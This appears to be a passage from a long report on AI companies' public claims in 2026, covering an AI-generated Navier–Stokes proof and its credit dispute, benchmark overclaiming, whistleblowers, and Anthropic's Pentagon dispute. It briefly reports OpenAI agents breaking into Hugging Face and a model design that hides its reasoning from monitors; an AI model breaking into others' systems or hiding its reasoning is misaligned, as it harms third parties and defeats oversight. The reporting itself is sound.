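Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

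Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the recent progress to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined infinitely many layers of smooth flow into a single flow that blew up, but the force this required was too rough to satisfy the Clay rules. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year trying to make the force smooth, with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In August 2026 they succeeded for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They then began making the AI-generated proof readable for people.

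OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the company's effort to 1 September, when staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August and set it to work on all the open problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

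The rumour was exaggerated, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved any Millennium Prize Problem. Some race models predict that a competitor who overestimates its rival will invest too much. OpenAI spent millions of dollars because of the rumour, but the spending did produce a result.

OpenAI used groups of AI agents, copies of a model that can run code and exchange messages. It gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem and some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best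 public model, took another 17 hours to produce a version that a computer could check.

Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) the agents produced on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

OpenAI describes more human direction than early coverage suggested. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* relied on Buckmaster's statement in reporting that OpenAI had completed the work with a single prompt. OpenAI says its staff chose the problems, moved the agents and reused their findings.

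### Two accounts of the same weekend

Buckmaster and Alpöge published first, two minutes before midnight on 7 September. They had wanted more time, but felt they had to hurry once word of their work reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI announced its result about 12 hours after they published. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* criticised the company for presenting its result on a press call without releasing the proof, but OpenAI released the paper and the machine-checkable files soon afterwards.

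Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI focused on the version of the problem with an outside force only after hearing about his and Alpöge's work. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and got no answer. He also says that in calls on 6 September, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, wanted to exclude Alpöge from authorship because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

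Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", Forkast reports. He told a press briefing that OpenAI had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem. OpenAI also gives a different reason for the calls, saying that it believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too and that it offered a joint announcement recognising their priority. The Next Web found no independent account of the conversations, so outsiders cannot tell which version is right.

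There is better evidence on whether OpenAI copied the mathematics. Scientific American described OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes as similar to Alpöge and Buckmaster's, while Altman wrote on X that the approaches appeared to be different. Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University, support Altman in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). They explain that Alpöge and Buckmaster amplify finer and finer layers of oscillation, whereas OpenAI's proof adds pulses to a collapsing vortex. Copying therefore looks unlikely, but OpenAI might still have devoted fewer agents to the forced version without the rumour.

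Whether the pair's sessions were used as training data is harder to settle. OpenAI considers it unlikely but says it "cannot rule out" that the sessions, with identifying details removed, contributed to improving its models. Axios and Willison both drew attention to this candid admission. A flat denial might have attracted less criticism, and nobody outside the company could have disproved it.

The race made the papers harder to read. Like the structural biologists who hurried to publish, Buckmaster and Alpöge released rougher work than they wanted. One of the three results concerns fluid in porous materials. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) describes how its authors used many ideas of their own to simplify an overly complicated proof of it by Claude. The paper also promises readable proofs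 of the other two results. Buckmaster's frankness about the slop does not seem to have lost the pair much respect. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, called their work a "remarkable achievement".

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Both teams wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program checks every step, and if it finds no gaps or extra assumptions, the theorem in the file follows from the basic rules of mathematics. Few claims by AI developers are easier to check, and readers can do so without trusting OpenAI or the model that wrote the file, much as any buyer can count the apples in Grossman's box.

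Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the one its authors meant. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, describes an inequality that contained n^(3/2). The Lean version used whole-number division, in which 3/2 is 1, so the term became n. AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, quickly proved the wrong inequality before anyone noticed the error. Rute (2025), writing on a forum for Lean users, recommends that mathematicians agree on a formal statement before anyone tries to prove it, though he warns that the agreed statement could also be wrong.

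Lean also does not check the paper that accompanies the file. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative when x is 0, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra's Lean version used the correct factorisation, so it passed the check even though the original proof was wrong.

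Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five, so the code proves less than the paper states. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They conclude that the Lean file supports the theorem but gives no assurance about the written proof, though they do not claim it is wrong.

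The choice of problem statement matters more to anyone outside mathematics. The Clay Institute lists four statements, and proving any one would resolve the prize problem. Statements A and B set the outside force to zero and assert that the fluid always stays smooth. Statements C and D allow a smooth force and assert that some flows break down. OpenAI proved C and D, which it describes as the versions that amount to a disproof, but all four statements could be true.

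Scientific American notes that many experts state the problem without a force, and some may feel that OpenAI found a loophole. OpenAI's force is smooth but not analytic (an analytic function's values near one point determine it everywhere). *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) proves that flows in a related class stay regular near the suspected singularity if the force is analytic. Zero is an analytic function, so flows in that class cannot blow up without a force. The claim that AI solved the Clay problem as written is well supported, but it would be an overclaim to say AI showed that fluids can blow up by themselves.

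### Where the proof stands

By early November 2026, no mathematician appeared to have found a fatal error. Lei and Ren have rewritten the argument in two parts totalling more than 280 pages, compared with 166 for OpenAI's paper. They claim no original result. In their version, a swirling flow collapses towards a point, which by itself would require an infinite force. Rapidly oscillating pulses carry momentum that cancels the infinite part on average, and repeated corrections reduce the errors until the remaining force is smooth. If the singularity occurs at time 1, the top speed shortly before it is at least

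c(1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2)

where c is a constant and δ a small positive number. Each time the remaining time shrinks to a hundredth, this minimum speed rises slightly more than tenfold. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, call OpenAI's work "a major advance".

Mathematicians have not yet fully accepted the proof. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026), which appeared in November, notes that specialists are still verifying the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* says the mismatch between the paper and the Lean code is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in an approved outlet, a wait of at least two years and general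 acceptance by mathematicians, so the institute could not consider the proof before late 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

OpenAI has since made a claim that outsiders cannot check. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved part of another Millennium Prize Problem, the existence of the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it. Checking a proof before publishing it is cautious, but OpenAI announced the result before the check was finished, so it can benefit from the claim in the meantime.

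### Four shorter disputes

The cases below involve smaller claims. The Erdős problems are a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. LMArena is a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer.

| Claim | What rivals were doing | The check | Time to correction | Cost to the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2025: a model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Google DeepMind had an equal score and was waiting for official marking | Three former medallists marked the answers for OpenAI, which published them | No correction to the score | Criticism for announcing early |
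| OpenAI staff, October 2025: GPT-5 had solved 10 open Erdős problems | Google DeepMind was also promoting its mathematical results | The keeper of the problem list said the solutions were already in the literature | About two days | Deleted posts and public ridicule |
| Meta, April 2025: Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena | Google, OpenAI and others were competing for the top places | LMArena tested the version that Meta had released, which ranked 32nd | Under a week | Lost credibility and, by one account, a shake-up at Meta |
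| Anthropic, September 2026: Claude helped discover a new enzyme system | OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof two weeks earlier | A Copenhagen group gave its own account of the discovery | Disputed the same month, not settled | Not yet clear |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose models both scored 35 points out of 42 at the Olympiad, disagreed about when the results should have been announced. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the organisers wanted experts to verify the results and the students to be applauded first. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that his company had waited until after the closing ceremony, as an organiser had asked. OpenAI announced its score two days before Google DeepMind and got the first headlines, although its score had been checked less rigorously than Google DeepMind's, which was officially certified.

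In the Erdős case, OpenAI staff described a literature search as if it were a discovery. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which is useful but much less impressive than solving the problems. Bubeck, who had also promoted the result, acknowledged the point and deleted his post. Hassabis, a rival, helped publicise the error by calling the episode embarrassing, but Bloom had the knowledge to correct it.

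Meta's LMArena score for Llama 4 came from an experimental version that the company had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. Yann LeCun, who had left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start his own AI company, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit", with different versions used for different tests, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun's new company gave him some reason to criticise Meta, but his account fits what LMArena had found.

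Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) that Anthropic claimed Claude had helped discover an enzyme system. The New York Times then reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The dispute is more about credit for the discovery than about the enzyme system itself, which may be exactly as Anthropic described it. If the group's account is right, the episode is weaker evidence of what Claude can discover without being given other researchers' findings.

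### Accurate scores that mislead

A correct benchmark score can still give a false impression. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that people can solve without instructions. On the day of the release, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers.

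The higher figure measures what Astra can do with software designed for it, which may matter most to customers who can use the same software. The lower one is better for comparing models, because the foundation uses the standard harness for all of them. It was still about double the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored in July, so OpenAI led on either figure.

The amount of computing time used in a test can also affect a model's score. In December 2024 OpenAI said that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when no other model exceeded 2%. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing time or a different subset of the problems. The public model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested. OpenAI's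 original figure may have been accurate, but customers who expected 25% from the product would have been disappointed.

Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions, and chance shifts each one's rating with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes would gradually remove the error, but the company may already have used the rating in its launch.

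*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. It also estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, which a developer can use to train models that appeal to the site's visitors. LMArena disputed some of the figures and said its rules on private testing were public. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models also compete on the site, so their employer had a commercial interest in exposing the practice. Competition might be expected to make claims more honest in this way.

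Flaws in a test can make scores too low or too high. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems for models to fix. OpenAI, which had helped create it, audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. These checks lowered models' scores, but OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raised their scores. A score above about 84% would be suspicious, because a model that had never seen the answers would probably lose marks on many of the faulty problems. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it and found flaws there too.

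### Claims that held up

Outside checks have also confirmed impressive claims. The Olympiad's markers certified Google DeepMind's score. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a score of 97.6% on Epoch's corrected problem set. Epoch then said the tier was too easy to be useful. OpenAI's claim about Navier–Stokes was much bolder than what its staff had claimed about the Erdős problems a year earlier, and the company gave outsiders much better means of checking it.

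Some claims are premature rather than false. In January 2026, three months after the Erdős posts, Tao reported that AI had solved one of the problems more or less autonomously, and that no one could find an earlier solution. The October claim was unsupported when OpenAI's staff made it, but it was less misleading about the near future than those who ridiculed it suggested.

A prediction can also get the direction of change right but the timing wrong. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's new code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Even at Anthropic, the change came later than he predicted. The company also measured this share itself, and one AI company's code is a poor guide to everyone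 else's. Even so, a forecast of little change would have been less accurate.

Independent forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong track records gave AI an average chance of 2.3% of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Developers can underestimate their own systems too. Brown said of the Millennium Prize Problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Discounting every bold claim about AI mathematics since 2022 would have led to serious mistakes.

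### Why disputed cases give no rate

These disputes, like the case histories from outside AI, cannot show how often anyone overclaims. Accurate scores rarely make news and some false ones go unnoticed, so the true rate could be lower or higher than a list of scandals suggests.

Epoch's test of o3 shows what a better measure would involve, but it covers one model on one benchmark. To estimate how often published scores fail to hold up, researchers would need to collect every score developers published over a year, choose a random sample, and rerun the tests on the public models with a fixed harness and computing budget. They would also need to separate differences caused by the harness from differences the developer could not explain. To test the effect of competition, they could compare scores published within days of a rival's launch with those published in quieter months.

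Even that study would cover only models that outsiders can run. For unreleased models and internal safety tests, the people who work at a company are best placed to compare what it says with what it knows.

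## Testimony from people inside AI companies

Employees who reveal that their company's public claims do not match what it knows may suffer for it, and this risk affects who speaks and what they are willing to reveal.

### What an employee can lose

The largest sum an employee has at stake is often their equity, or shares in the company. Shares usually vest, or become the employee's own, over time, and anyone who leaves early forfeits those that haven't vested. Even an employee who keeps every share has a financial reason to stay quiet, because a damaging disclosure could make the shares worth less.

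Contracts can also restrict what employees say. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when it relies only on public facts. Competition makes technical secrets more valuable, which gives companies a reason to guard them more strictly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to the company. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic said its employees should share information with METR, except in certain categories, such as the design of its models, which it considered too likely to leak. An employee who thinks a new design is dangerous may therefore be unable to explain why to METR's staff.

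Critics can also lose influence if managers leave them out of meetings or give them other work, and outsiders would probably never hear of it. For a report commissioned by the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone's chief executive said that many of those who shared concerns expected to lose their say in later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*. In testimonies collected by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems might escape human control, insiders say that labs celebrate the people who build models more than those who urge caution. This can discourage ambitious people from urging caution even if no one punishes critics, because they tend to choose work that their colleagues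 admire.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after the news site Vox published the terms. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but the threat alone could have kept people quiet.

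In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Semafor's *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns* (2024) quotes their statement that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

In 2023 Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, co-wrote an academic paper that compared the company's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. *The New York Times* reported that Altman complained to her and told colleagues that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner later said that he had lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. A person familiar with Altman's view told *The New Yorker* that he had been clumsy in trying to remove her but had not tried to manipulate the board. The directors dismissed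 Altman that November, but he returned within days and Toner left. The directors had other complaints about him, so the paper was at most part of the reason for his dismissal.

### People who resigned

In December 2025 *Wired* reported, citing four people, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company, told colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but, as the leading developer, also had to take responsibility for outcomes. A spokesman said the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Outsiders could settle much of this if they could check whether OpenAI published the studies the team began.

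*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that two researchers left leading AI developers in the same week of February 2026. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI when it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and warned that advertising based on people's private conversations could be used to manipulate them. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" from several crises, not only AI, and that he had seen constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Anthropic thanked him for his work and said he had not been its head of safety. Neither case is strong evidence of overclaiming, because Hitzig objected to a business decision and Sharma described the pressure only in general terms.

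Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention. Coxon had trained models at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build systems that improve themselves. In his posts, which Yeniçağ printed in Turkish under the title *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press and admit their fears in private. If so, some developers understate the danger in public, though critics often accuse them of exaggerating it to advertise their models. Their public and private views may differ only in degree, since both Altman and Amodei have publicly warned of serious harm.

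Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up the shares suggests he meant what he wrote, though it doesn't show that he is right. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he still owns shares in OpenAI, a competitor. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he considered the company's safety efforts sincere, and that Anthropic did not immediately comment on his departure. Critics noted that he released no documents and alleged no specific wrongdoing, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. His testimony is therefore mainly a forecast about competition by someone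 who knows the industry well.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the start of October, had more direct knowledge of its public safety claims because he had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of its current safety framework. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he wrote in an essay for *The Atlantic* that the company was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He mainly criticised OpenAI's lack of caution rather than its honesty. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a few days before his essay appeared.

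### Dismissals with two explanations

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed its plan for an adult mode in ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. The company says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her concerns played no part. She denies discriminating against anyone. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger protection of whistleblowers, say the dismissal came within weeks of her objections, but concede that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation.

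A second dispute began on 1 October, when OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had worked on keeping AI systems' reasoning visible. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can help people notice when a model is planning something it should not. Balesni had circulated a proposal that companies should agree to avoid designs that hide this reasoning. He says he also gave Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

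On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI searched for the source of the leak and, according to Balesni, its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspect. The investigators examined the researchers' phones and found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Hindustan Times reports that Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

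Their accounts of the dismissals differ. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI months earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

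OpenAI says the three fired researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the company's full statement, which mentions a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described but does not specify it. OpenAI told NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. It also said it agreed with their recommendations.

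In April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished the three for their views. Either way, competition probably contributed, because OpenAI was protecting a design that could give it an advantage over rivals. The company may also have had a safety reason for secrecy. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried publicly that the press report could start a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

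The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking up even if OpenAI's account is accurate, since employees who haven't seen the evidence can't rule out retaliation. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders.

### Employees who speak openly and stay

Other employees have made alarming statements under their own names and stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment science), publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind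 wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all", according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026). Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, said he would give up his stake in the company for a 1% increase in humanity's chance of survival, according to Reporter.gr.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed an open letter in July calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Wang was among them, and OpenAI fired her within three months, but no mass dismissal of signatories followed. A company would struggle to fire hundreds of scarce specialists whom its competitors would gladly hire. Competition for staff can therefore protect critics, even if companies find the criticism unwelcome because they are also competing for customers.

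Speaking out also seems to become less risky as more people do it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, told *The New York Times* that insiders had long feared looking too alarmist, and described the statements after Coxon's resignation as "a bit of a dam break". One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public". Some staff then urged their executives to pause development. Insiders who spoke to Gladstone had expected to lose influence if they criticised publicly, but Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for four months, probably gained far more influence by leaving than he had there.

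General warnings may be safer for employees than specific ones. A statement that AI could kill everyone reveals no trade secret and applies equally to every company, while a detailed account of a fault in the next model could help competitors. The dismissed researchers' work involved secret designs. But some current employees have criticised their own companies' practices. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct".

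Many others speak only anonymously. In November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic that it might hold back a model "even when it costs us". Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds that some staff think executives are out of touch with the risks. Anonymity lets people speak who otherwise would not, but readers cannot judge what each source could have known.

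### How typical these accounts are

People who resign in protest are unrepresentative of staff. They are probably more worried than those who stay, and they may have other motives. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. Those who stay are also unrepresentative, because they have more to lose by criticising their employer and the most worried may already have left.

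No published survey appears to show what share of AI company staff feel able to raise concerns. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, has invited employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI to take an anonymous survey and has promised a report. Because employees choose whether to answer, those with grievances may be overrepresented, and those who fear exposure may stay away despite the anonymity. To estimate the share among all staff, AIWI would need to know how the people who answered differ from those who did not.

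Company policies reveal little about what happens in practice. In answers included in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public policy on raising concerns, while Anthropic and xAI said theirs were not public. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint.

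Testing for retaliation would require comparing employees who raised concerns with similar employees who did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one year a company dismisses 2% of the employees who raised no concerns and 4 of the 100 who did. The second rate is twice as high, but chance alone would produce four or more dismissals in a group of 100 about one year in seven. Researchers would need records of dismissals, demotions and lost projects from several companies over several years. The companies hold those records, and publishing them could expose the companies to lawsuits and help their rivals recruit.

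## What warnings have cost and earned AI companies

Customers can leave a company that admits a limit or a risk, and governments can exclude it. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which has warned about AI more insistently than most of its rivals. In 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from federal work, and the company's revenue grew several times over.

### The Pentagon dispute

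American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and neither side disputes most of her account.

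Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions, but it still would not let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its argument against surveillance was about policy, that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. It also said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which was plain candour because it was telling a large customer about a shortcoming in its own product.

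On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

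OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Competition therefore made it easier for the Pentagon to drop Anthropic and gave a rival the chance to take its place. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI said it had agreed were "safety theater", in effect accusing a competitor of overclaiming.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they stood, though it was seeking an injunction and so had reason to choose a high estimate. Lin limited the damage by suspending the measures on 26 March.

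### Punished for speaking or for refusing?

The government's case is mainly about control. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor who can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, complained that the company had proposed that the department phone it in real time to request exceptions to its restrictions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. A commander who can't be sure that software will keep working during an operation has a serious problem, however good the vendor's motives.

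Judge Lin was not persuaded, and her ruling of 27 August found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the two restrictions were only contractual. Before the department acted, Amodei had told it that he had no objection to that operation. Michael wrote in his memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also acted as if it did not fear sabotage. It had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and the day after the formal designation Michael wrote to Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

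The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting regulation. One of the majority's better arguments, reported in the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, was that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through the company's years of public advocacy.

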